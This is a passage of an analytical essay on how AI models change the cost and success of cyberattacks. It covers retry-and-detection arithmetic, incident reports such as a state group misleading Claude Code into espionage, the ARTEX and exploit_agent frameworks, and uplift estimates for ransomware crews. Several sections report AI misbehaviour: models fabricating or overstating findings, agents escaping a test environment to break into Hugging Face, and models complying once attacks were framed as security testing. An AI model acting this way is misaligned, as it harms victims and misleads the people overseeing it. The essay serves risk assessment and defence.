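Now suppose that after each failure there is a probability d that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out. To get another attempt, the attacker has to fail without being caught, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives the chance of ever succeeding, even with endless money:

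p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

For p = 30% and d = 50%, this is 46%. The rates in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of being caught after a failure | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 30% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 3% | None | 3% | 14% | 26% | 100% |
| 3% | 50% | 3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

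When defenders can detect failed attempts, nearly all the benefit of retrying comes from the first few attempts. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 44% chance of succeeding within three attempts, and unlimited further money adds only 2 percentage points. Detection lowers an unreliable model's chances even more. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would eventually break into a network that nobody watches, but would rarely break into one where half of the failures raise an alarm that somebody acts on.

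Against an active defender, a more reliable model is therefore worth much more than its cost per success suggests. Raising p from 30% to 60% halves the cost per success. With d = 50%, it also raises the limit from 46% to 75%, which the weaker model could not reach with any number of retries. Irregular likewise says that cost is the wrong measure for an attacker, often a state, who is after one specific system and would face serious consequences if caught. Such an attacker needs a high chance of success in very few attempts.

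The formula still overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it assumes that defenders can only catch failed attempts. A team watching the network might also stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

### More targets at once

An attacker who doesn't care which company pays can move on to another one after being caught. Each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of working, whether it is the third on Marlow Freight or the first on another company, so detection doesn't change the model cost per success. At $425 per run and a 30% success rate, the crew pays about $1,417 in model use for each company it breaks into.

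Detection does raise the cost of finding new victims. Suppose the crew buys a foothold in each company for $2,000. Without detection, it can keep trying until it succeeds, so each success costs about $3,400 in total. If half of its failures get it shut out, it succeeds at only 46% of the companies it pays to enter, and each success costs about $5,750. Being caught can also expose the crew's servers and methods, which would make later attempts harder.

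Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes what might follow if skilled attacks become cheap in this way. Many defenders rely, often without realising it, on what Irregular calls attacker scarcity. Skilled attackers are rare and have limited time, so they concentrate on valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them even if its security is poor, because attacking it isn't worth a week of an expert's time. If a model makes the hardest steps cheap, the attacker can target that company as well.

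Irregular argues that a model changes the economics of attacks whenever it speeds up steps that used to require a specialist, even if a person still directs the operation. Its evidence is results on test challenges, such as forging digital signatures. The essay includes no prices or count of real attacks, so it makes a plausible case that models lead to more attacks on small companies but doesn't show that this has happened.

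Irregular also expects the burden to fall more heavily on defenders, because an attacker can pick the weakest point while a defender has to review every alert, including those from failed attempts. A hundred failed attempts might cost an attacker a few thousand dollars and still take up much of a small security team's week. Irregular is a security company, however, and has a commercial interest in the warning.

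### Whether the bigger spender wins

Breunig took AISI's results to mean that security is becoming a spending contest. He compared it to proof of work, in which computers compete for cryptocurrency by doing more computation. To protect a system, its owner would have to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers do. He thought cheaper tokens would not change this, because both sides would buy more, up to the market value of an exploit. Widely used open-source software might be well protected, since many companies could share the cost of checking it, although it is also a more valuable target.

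His argument relies partly on the claim that the models showed no diminishing returns at 100 million tokens, but AISI said only that they were still making progress. Under a logarithmic law, a model can keep improving indefinitely while each additional dollar buys less improvement. An attacker with ten times the money would therefore have an advantage, but much less than a tenfold one.

The programmer antirez rejects the analogy altogether. Enough computation will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a program contains only so many states to explore, and a model has only so many useful ideas about it. After enough attempts, antirez argues, the limit is the model's intelligence, not the number of attempts.

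AISI's results support both of them to some extent. On its single tasks, all ten models it tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through despite having tokens left. Spending more seems to help mainly models that are already capable of the attack.

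How much defenders gain from a larger budget may depend on the kind of work. Kassianik and colleagues also gave models the logs of a simulated attack and asked them to reconstruct it. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The extra money often went on more searches after the model had already missed the crucial piece of evidence. Because the logs and questions are old and public, some models could answer about half the questions without looking at the logs. That makes the absolute scores unreliable, but it matters less when comparing one model at two budgets. Breunig, however, is writing about defenders who look for flaws in their own software before an attacker does. That is the same work as the attacker's first step, so it should benefit from a larger budget in much the same way.

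### Where money stops helping

More spending cannot always make up for an ability the model lacks. If Opus 4.6 had kept gaining steps on The Last Ones at the same rate, it would have needed almost 700 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, at about $57,000 per run. The estimate holds only if the model could do every later step. Evidence from weaker models suggests that they reach steps where more tokens achieve nothing. The attacker then needs a better model or a person who knows what to do.

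Safeguards can also make money irrelevant. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of its attempts at the CTFs and solved 9%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all of them. After the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification, Sol solved 87%. Other things may have changed between the two tests, but the increase is far larger than any the same researchers achieved by raising a budget.

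For attacks that the best models can already complete, model use is now cheap enough that other limits matter more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so $100,000 would pay for about 600 successful runs on a network like Zero Energy. A ransomware crew would need far more than that to find 600 suitable companies, get a foothold in each, go through the stolen files and negotiate 600 payments. Doubling its model budget would add very little until it had solved those problems.

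## What has been seen in real attacks

Real attacks involve ordinary victims and defenders who might notice an intruder, both of which AISI's simulated networks lacked. But these attacks have no control group, so nobody knows what the same operator would have achieved without a model. The amount of human direction also varies widely, from cases where people approved every major step to one where the agents had no hostile operator.

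### A state espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

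The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which they misled about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions: whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

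In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. People contributed about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic puts the human share of the whole campaign at 10 to 20%, presumably because choosing targets and starting each operation took more time.

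Anthropic inferred these percentages from the number and pace of requests, so they measure activity rather than contribution to the outcome. A model can make thousands of requests that achieve little. A ten-minute decision to avoid a closely watched server might matter more than four hours of scanning.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, and the operators had to catch these errors. For example, it reported logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign used a 2025 model, but XBOW's experts found that Mythos Preview still overstated the importance of its findings in 2026.

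I think Claude probably helped GTG-1002 mainly by letting a small team work on many targets at once. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which a state service's specialists know how to use. If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one in six of its targets. That is a poor success rate for a contractor but may be a good one for a spy agency if those five include a government department.

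Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's report because it gave no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that others could look for in their own logs. It also does not name the victims. Without these details, outsiders cannot check the attribution or the 80 to 90% estimate. Anthropic's own account of the campaign is incomplete, because the company could see only what happened through Claude and believes the operators later passed their access to other teams.

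### A year of banned accounts

One campaign cannot show what attackers usually do with a model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to the tactics and techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK database. The 832 are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because the company knew enough about them to do the matching.

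The accounts used AI at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Writing malware was the most common use, at 67.3% of accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A summary on the website jc-aiwiki counts 13,873 separate actions, or about 17 per account. It also reports that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones less in technical skill than in how many stages of the attack they had connected into one automated system, a pattern that GTG-1002 fits.

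The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six, according to the news site HODL FM. Anthropic also saw less skilled users get the model to carry out steps that follow a break-in, such as moving between machines. These steps used to require technical knowledge.

The increase from 33% to 56% may partly reflect changes in who uses Claude and whom Anthropic catches. Suppose 33 of 100 banned accounts were medium risk or higher in the first half of the year. If 41 of the 67 low-risk users then switched to another company's model, the share would rise to 56% (33 of 59) with no additional dangerous users. Better detection of complex attacks would also raise the share. The study is good evidence of what attackers try to do with Claude, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed or whether their numbers have grown.

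### Google's reports and an unattended exploit system

Google's threat analysts investigate break-ins through its incident-response unit, Mandiant, and watch for misuse of its Gemini models. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

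ITPro reports that by September, Google knew of a criminal who took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and written instructions for the AI agents, and ran the operation from another organisation's cloud systems.

The next report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026), describes attackers moving from simple prompts to multi-agent frameworks. These frameworks run several copies of a model, give each copy part of the attack and pass results between them.

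The report's main finding is a framework called exploit_agent, which Google discovered on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework compared web applications before and after security updates, identified the flaw that the update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without a human in the loop.

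The claim covers only those two stages. A person still had to build the system, connect it to several models and decide what to do with the results. Activity on the server suggests that its operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held stolen data, so the operator had broken into at least one system, but the published accounts do not make clear how many victims there were or whether exploit_agent or the person running it carried out each break-in. The system was labelled a "pilot" in a note in its configuration.

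The flaws were n-days. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Hindustan Times that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at a larger scale.

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes attacks that used two flaws in a system offices use to manage printers. Four days after the flaws were disclosed, a security firm saw one attacker hitting hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to help build the exploit and choose the targets. Within minutes of getting into one company, the attacker controlled the most powerful account on its network.

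Google also found that the frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous activity, leave recognisable traces in their code and sometimes produce made-up details or even targets. Attackers' use of AI creates work for defenders even when it fails. After the makers of PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, fixed two flaws in October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, and security teams had to check them.

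Google's forecasts go well beyond these observations. It expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of the November report, or between February and May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. It also expects the frameworks to become stealthier. The exploit_agent case makes the first forecast more plausible but provides little evidence about the second, because Google found the system on an exposed server.

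### One free kit, many operators

ARTEX, an open-source framework published in July 2026, has been used against more confirmed victims than exploit_agent. Its developer says he meant it for authorised security tests. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands, using whichever language model the operator has connected.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that various attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. They attacked South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Vehent's *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026) reports that seven such institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. CrowdStrike, a security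 company, identified the tool from files it recovered from the attackers' servers.

States also use ARTEX. Microsoft linked it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, in an attack that went through the IT supplier ConnectWise. Google tracks a campaign that overlaps with this group's activity and includes confirmed breaches in the US and Europe, according to *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* from the Japanese technology site @IT. CrowdStrike claims that another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. That rate would be far higher than GTG-1002's a year earlier, but CrowdStrike and Anthropic may count breaches differently.

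Two other widely quoted figures are easy to misread. According to the FBI alert, the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But a copy of the alert published six days later in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins, and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* also treats the figure as attempts. The weaker claim seems safer. The FBI also cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, but nobody knows how many belong to criminals rather than legitimate testers.

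Accounts of the attacks emphasise speed, but they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Case | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ARTEX intrusions (FBI) | Choosing the target | Privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Typical intrusion in the campaign Google tracks | First compromised account | Deep access to systems | About 4 hours |
| Fastest intrusion in that campaign | First compromised account | Deep access to systems | 15 minutes |
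| Incidents in India (CERT-In) | Break-in | Damage | "From days to a few hours" |

Only the last row compares attacks with and without these tools. It comes from CERT-In, India's cyber-security agency, as reported by Hindustan Times. A skilled person with a working administrator's login could reach deep into a badly run network in 15 minutes without these tools, so the fastest time is less informative than the typical one.

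The attempts sometimes failed. @IT describes cases in which endpoint protection stopped the agents from moving to other machines, or the agents lacked the permissions they needed. In one intrusion, errors suggested that several agents working towards the same goal had overwritten each other's work. The agents then rewrote their scripts and tried again, much as models do on a cyber range.

These attacks provide little evidence about frontier models. ARTEX can connect to Claude or GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers most often used cheaper Chinese models, mainly from the DeepSeek Flash family. They chose these models partly for their price and partly because the models did not visibly refuse when the operator presented the work as a security test. Vehent also attributes the recent campaigns to mid-tier open-weight models. The baseline for judging a stronger model therefore now includes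 what an attacker can do with ARTEX and DeepSeek.

The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex campaigns. This fits the tests in which agents solved RAND's challenges almost unaided. But the best-documented users include state-aligned groups, so the known attacks are weak evidence of what novices can do.

Some attackers do not pay for the models they use. Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents on decoy systems and found an operation that used stolen keys for AI services to fund its search for more keys, The Vanguard USA reports. Mandiant investigated cases in which attackers ran up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day, according to Help Net Security. Others sell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A group with little money can therefore use a large number of tokens, at least until the victim notices the charges.

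Reports from Asia outside South Korea are less conclusive. Google tracked an attacker using a modified version of another framework, PentAGI, against organisations there between late August and early October. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes the activity as reconnaissance and vulnerability scanning, which is well short of a break-in.

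### An intrusion with no hostile operator

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, OpenAI said the agents had escaped their testing environment and reached parts of Hugging Face's systems through exposed login details and software vulnerabilities. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and that it misled the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

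The incident mainly shows that recent models can get into a live company's systems without anyone directing them to, so their successes on cyber ranges were not only a product of simulated networks. But one incident gives no success rate, and the agents came from a laboratory that could give them more computing power and fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer gets. It also doesn't show how much a criminal would have gained, since nobody was trying to extort money or sell the data.

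### An attack attributed to AI because of its speed

On 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an attempt to get into its systems. It took several services offline as a precaution, but payments continued, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The department said it had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details.

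Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. In the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Downing Street's statement was more cautious, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

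The attack's speed is evidence that AI was involved, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. Suppose that 30% of attacks like this one use AI, and that those attacks are four times as likely as the others to move this quickly. Seeing that speed would then raise the probability of AI involvement from 30% to 63%. The government may have stronger evidence that it has not published. Based on what it has published, AI involvement seems likely, but the attack is not yet useful evidence of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

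The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which compromised systems or interrupted services. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028.

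During a period of alarm, people can also mistake unrelated failures for AI attacks. In mid-November, the FBI's alert about ARTEX coincided with a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at several large banks. Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these to ARTEX or AI.

### Why the record is lopsided

Each organisation that reports on AI in attacks sees only part of what happens. Anthropic can read what an attacker asks Claude to do but often cannot tell whether the attack worked. It sees nothing when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, and Vehent points out that banning accounts doesn't stop such attackers. A study of Claude accounts would therefore miss most of the ARTEX attacks, and the users it includes may be those who accept the risk of a ban or don't understand it.

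Victims can see that somebody tried 500 logins and copied a database, but not whether a person, a script or a model chose those actions. In the best-documented cases, investigators had records from the attacker's side: Anthropic had the conversations, Google found an exposed server, and CrowdStrike recovered files from the operators' infrastructure. The Google and CrowdStrike cases depended on access to the attackers' own machines, which careful operators would try to prevent. So the record probably underrepresents skilled teams that use AI quietly, which matter most for estimating what a well-funded operator can do.

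Failed attacks rarely become public, and a list of only successful ones makes the models look more reliable than they are. Most of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets appear to have kept the group out, but without Anthropic's records nobody would have known how many attempts had failed. Agents can also mislead investigators as well as their own operators. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon could not verify the successes that ARTEX agents claimed against systems outside Amazon's monitoring.

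Many of the organisations that publish these findings also sell protection. On the day of its November threat report, Google published a post called *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) that promoted its own AI defence product, even though it was forecasting that fully autonomous attacks were still three to six months away. The report also recommends Gemini models for defence, according to Hindustan Times. This doesn't make the findings false. Google also published evidence that the attackers' tools were noisy and error-prone, and Anthropic's disclosure was partly against its own interest, since it showed that its safeguards had failed for a time. But the details of each case deserve more weight than the headlines.

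Victims may also have an incentive to blame AI. An attack by an advanced AI system sounds less embarrassing than one through an old, unpatched flaw, even though AI attacks often exploit such flaws.

### Whether attacks or losses have risen

The number of reported AI attacks has clearly risen, but it can rise without any increase in harm. Roughly:

reported AI attacks = all attacks × share that use AI × share of those that investigators recognise

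Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in each of two years. In the first year, 10% use AI and investigators recognise 20% of those, so they report 20. In the second, 40% use AI and investigators recognise 50% of those, so they report 200. The reported number has grown tenfold, although the total number of attacks is the same. The share of attacks that use AI and the share of those that investigators recognise have probably both risen in 2026, since the frameworks are new and security companies have started looking for them.

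According to Hindustan Times, Google found that disclosures of new flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. But defenders add to the disclosures when they use AI to find and report flaws in their own software, and researchers publish exploits too, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean there were more victims.

The number of zero-days that attackers used is closer to a measure of harm. It averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, only slightly more than in 2025. If the cases were independent, 22 in a month would rarely happen by chance at that rate, so something probably did change in August. But a single group with several exploits could explain the increase, and one month isn't enough to show a trend. The count also doesn't show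 how many of these exploits were built with AI.

No published total of losses appears to separate AI-assisted attacks from the rest. In March 2026, Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". The frameworks spread only in the second half of 2026, and insurers and courts may take a year or more to settle the costs of an attack. The lack of a visible rise in losses is therefore weak evidence that losses have not risen.

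Better evidence would start with a yearly count of all serious attacks, made under the same rules each year and including attacks where no one suspects AI. Insurance claims and mandatory incident reports could supply the data if they recorded the size of each victim. If, as Irregular predicts, cheap attacks are spreading to companies that were once not worth the effort, small firms like Marlow Freight should make up a growing share of the victims.

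Comparing types of attack would help isolate AI's contribution. Suppose break-ins through recently patched flaws rose by 80% in a year, while thefts by bribed employees, where AI presumably helps less, rose by 20%. The 60-point difference would be a better estimate of AI's effect than the 80% increase, although other changes, such as a new ransomware market, could still distort it.

Decoy systems like Amazon's could supply some of the missing data, because they record failed attempts and don't depend on victims' reports. If companies ran the same decoys for several years, they could measure how soon attackers try each newly disclosed flaw and how many attempts come from AI agents. For real break-ins, investigators could record why they believe AI was involved, and separate cases where they have the attacker's logs from those where they infer it from the attack's speed.

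## What a well-funded human operator could achieve

No published trial appears to have measured how much a frontier model helps a well-funded operator. Aguirre and colleagues tested only people below expert level, and Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial of the most capable states attacking espionage targets. Any estimate has to combine evidence on which parts of an attack a model can do, how much time that saves, and what the operator could already do or buy without it.

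### What each stage needs

A model helps most where an attack depends on skilled labour. It helps less where the operator could already buy the result, and least where neither money nor labour can remove an obstacle quickly. The needs of the attack on Marlow Freight divide roughly as follows.

| Stage | Labour a model can replace | Goods money already buys | What money buys slowly or not at all |
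|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collecting names and software versions | Stolen staff and customer data | Knowing which systems Marlow can't do without |
| First access | Finding flaws, building exploits, writing emails | Logins, footholds, exploits | A willing insider |
| Moving through the network | Searching machines, gaining privileges, fixing failed attempts | Tools, hired specialists | A route where the network has none |
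| Staying hidden | Some adaptation of tools | Servers and accounts | Stealth against an active defender |
| Final objective | Sorting stolen files | Ready-made ransomware | Control of physical effects, reach to offline backups |
| Getting paid | Drafting and translating messages | Negotiators, money launderers | A victim who is able and willing to pay |

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI in hacking is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking these costs across a basket of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation. To find the bottlenecks, they studied timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in some past attacks. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend focusing measurement on bottlenecks, because a small gain there could quickly lead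 to more successful attacks.

Money can replace a model's help most directly in gaining first access to a company. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about a ransomware crew of ten people. The experts noted that eight access brokers account for 80% of listings, and that ransomware operators buy access and hand the harder targets to the better crews. A model's skill at gaining first access is therefore most useful when no broker is selling access to the companies the crew wants to attack.

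The experts disagreed widely about how much a model would help an attacker move between machines. Some doubted that it could do better than skilled people already do, while others thought that automating hours of trial and error would help a lot, though it might also set off alarms. One argument about gaining privileges was that success depends mostly on how the victim has set up its systems, so a model would add little unless it could find zero-days. That argument has weakened because GPT-6 Astra has found several. But a model still can't move to a machine that has no connection to the ones it controls.

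How much AI helps attackers stay hidden is harder to judge. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found evidence of AI helping with persistence only in research papers, not in reports of real attacks, although such reports seldom describe the individual steps. Models' relative strengths also seem to have changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the early-2025 model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, solved 40% of challenges on operational security, which includes evading detection, but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's later tests, Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and 52% on evasion. The tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but exploitation seems to have stopped being the bottleneck much sooner than stealth.

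Whether attackers get paid depends mainly on the victim. According to the experts, crews already set their demands by what a company can afford, since a larger demand might put it out of business. Many companies have a fixed policy on whether to pay, and police forces have professional negotiators. A better model can't make an insolvent company pay, though it might find more damaging files to threaten the victim with.

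### What better steps add up to

Murray and colleagues considered a crew attacking companies with 75 to 250 employees, a little smaller than Marlow. They estimated the crew's chance of success at each step without AI, then had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts and estimate the chances with AI.

| Step | Without AI | Best models of October 2025 | A model that solves both benchmarks |
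|---|---|---|---|
| First access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |

The last column may be the better guide to late-2026 models, which come close to solving Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. Differences of a few points mean little. For example, there is no good reason why a stronger model should be worse at getting victims to pay. It is more credible that the gain is larger at first access (an estimated 17 points) than at the steps that depend on how the victim arranged its network and backups (4 to 6 points).

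Four further steps, each with a success rate of about 80 to 90%, bring the chance that the whole technical attack works without AI to 6.4%. If a model made the first three steps in the table certain to succeed, the chance would rise to about 30% (0.064 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7)). The other attempts would still fail at the later steps, and with 30% of victims paying, about 9% of all attempts would earn a ransom.

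### How much time a model saves

A model can also let the same people carry out more attacks. Suppose a campaign takes 100 hours of work without AI. Let f be the share of that time that goes to tasks the model can take over, and s the number of times faster the model does them. The campaign then takes 100 × (1 − f) hours for the remaining work and 100 × f/s hours for the automated part, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

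This is Amdahl's law. With f = 0.8 and s = 10, the campaign takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even an infinitely fast model would leave the 20 hours of other work, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

The f in this formula is a share of time, which can be very different from a share of actions. If the 100 hours consisted of 900 commands that take two minutes each and 100 decisions that take 42 minutes each, automating all the commands would automate 90% of the actions but only 30% of the time. With s = 10, the speed-up would be 1.4 times, whereas wrongly using f = 0.9 would give 5.3. Using a share of actions can also understate the speed-up, since a single automated task, such as building an exploit, might otherwise take a week. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work for GTG-1002 is based on requests, so it can't be used as f.

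The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the model's work. If checking takes ten hours, the 28-hour campaign takes 38, and the speed-up falls to 2.6 times. A faster model won't shorten some delays at all, such as the four days Marlow's managers might take to answer a ransom note.

An operator who attacks many companies is limited by the staff's hours rather than by how long each campaign takes. If a campaign needs only 20 hours of human work and the model can run several campaigns at once, the staff can handle five in the time that one used to take, even if the model works no faster than a person. If each campaign also needs ten hours of checking, they can handle about three. The model's speed matters more against a company that watches its network, because the staff have to finish before somebody responds.

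### Published estimates for different attackers

RAND's scale of operational capacity roughly indicates what each tier of attacker can spend. Murray and colleagues describe an OC1 operation as one amateur working for several days with up to $1,000, and an OC2 operation as one to three people with about $10,000. An OC3 operation is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million, using attack infrastructure they already have.

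How the operator spends the money matters as much as the total. In Murray and colleagues' model, a ransomware crew with about $1 million makes 200 attempts a year, at an average of $5,000 each. A $425 run of an AI model would use about 9% of that. A group that spent the whole $1 million attacking one company could do far more research on it and wait for a good opportunity.

Murray and colleagues' nine risk models cover all five tiers, from phishing by an amateur to the theft of weapons designs by a state. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method. Researchers first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task. They combine the answers by drawing thousands of random samples from the experts' ranges, which gives a distribution of expected damage.

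With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's phishing. The gain did not consistently grow or shrink with the attacker's tier. Expected damage fell for top-tier espionage and for ransomware against large companies, mainly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to slow and mislead their users. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline ranges, which mechanically lowered some averages. These two results are therefore poor evidence that a frontier model would hold back a skilled team in 2026.

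The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small companies, the baseline is about $102 million of damage a year, from ten crews making 200 attempts each. With 2025 models, the 90% range is $9 million to $1.75 billion. Human experts estimated only this scenario. They expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger, though a few very high estimates pulled up their average. Only the simulated experts estimated uplift for state attackers.

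### Three operators

The three operators below are illustrative. Absolute capability means what each could do with a frontier model whose safeguards don't stop them. Uplift means how much more that is than what they could do with no AI.

| | One person, $500 | Skilled crew, $1 million | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tier | OC1 | OC3 | OC4 to OC5 |
| Absolute capability with AI | Some break-ins at poorly maintained targets | Dozens of successful attacks a year on small companies | Attacks on well-defended targets, and more of them |
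| Likely uplift | A large multiple of a tiny baseline | Several times as many successes | More operations, with a smaller rise in success rate |
| What still limits them | Making use of the access | Detection, payment, police | Stealth, knowledge of the target, insiders |

Even the person with $500 could pay for almost three runs at the median price of a success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network. But those runs started inside the network and used models without safeguards. The person would have to find a way in and get a model to cooperate, or use a cheaper open-weight model that can do less. They would then have to turn that access into money. Murray and colleagues' experts thought the hardest barrier to joining an established ransomware group was acceptance by the group, not technical skill. LockBit, one such group, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, many times this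 person's budget. Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to be accepted by such a group.

The crew already has the contacts and infrastructure it needs, so its gain is easier to estimate. Without AI, it would make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 6.4% of them, or about 13. The table assumes that the model does its share of the work ten times as fast as a person and that the crew uses all the time saved to attack more companies.

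| | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time automated | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Attempts per year | 270 | 430 | 710 |
| Effect on success | First access rises from 60% to 75% | Failures halve at the first three steps | First three steps become certain |
| Success rate per attempt | 8% | 16% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 22 | 68 | 218 |
| Compared with no AI | 1.7 times | 5.3 times | 17 times |

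The 6.4% and the step rates come from Murray and colleagues, but the effects of AI in the table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, so these figures are not a forecast. They do show how two moderate gains combine. In the central case, the crew makes 2.2 times as many attempts and succeeds at 2.4 times the rate.

Ransomware crews probably could not all achieve the central case at once. Murray and colleagues assume that there are about 200 crews of this size and that a successful attack earns $165,000 on average, including attacks where the victim refuses to pay. At 68 successes a year, each crew would collect about $11 million, and all 200 would collect $2.2 billion. Total ransom payments in 2024 were $813 million, according to Chainalysis (cited by Murray and colleagues). Insurers, victims and police would probably respond long before payments nearly tripled.

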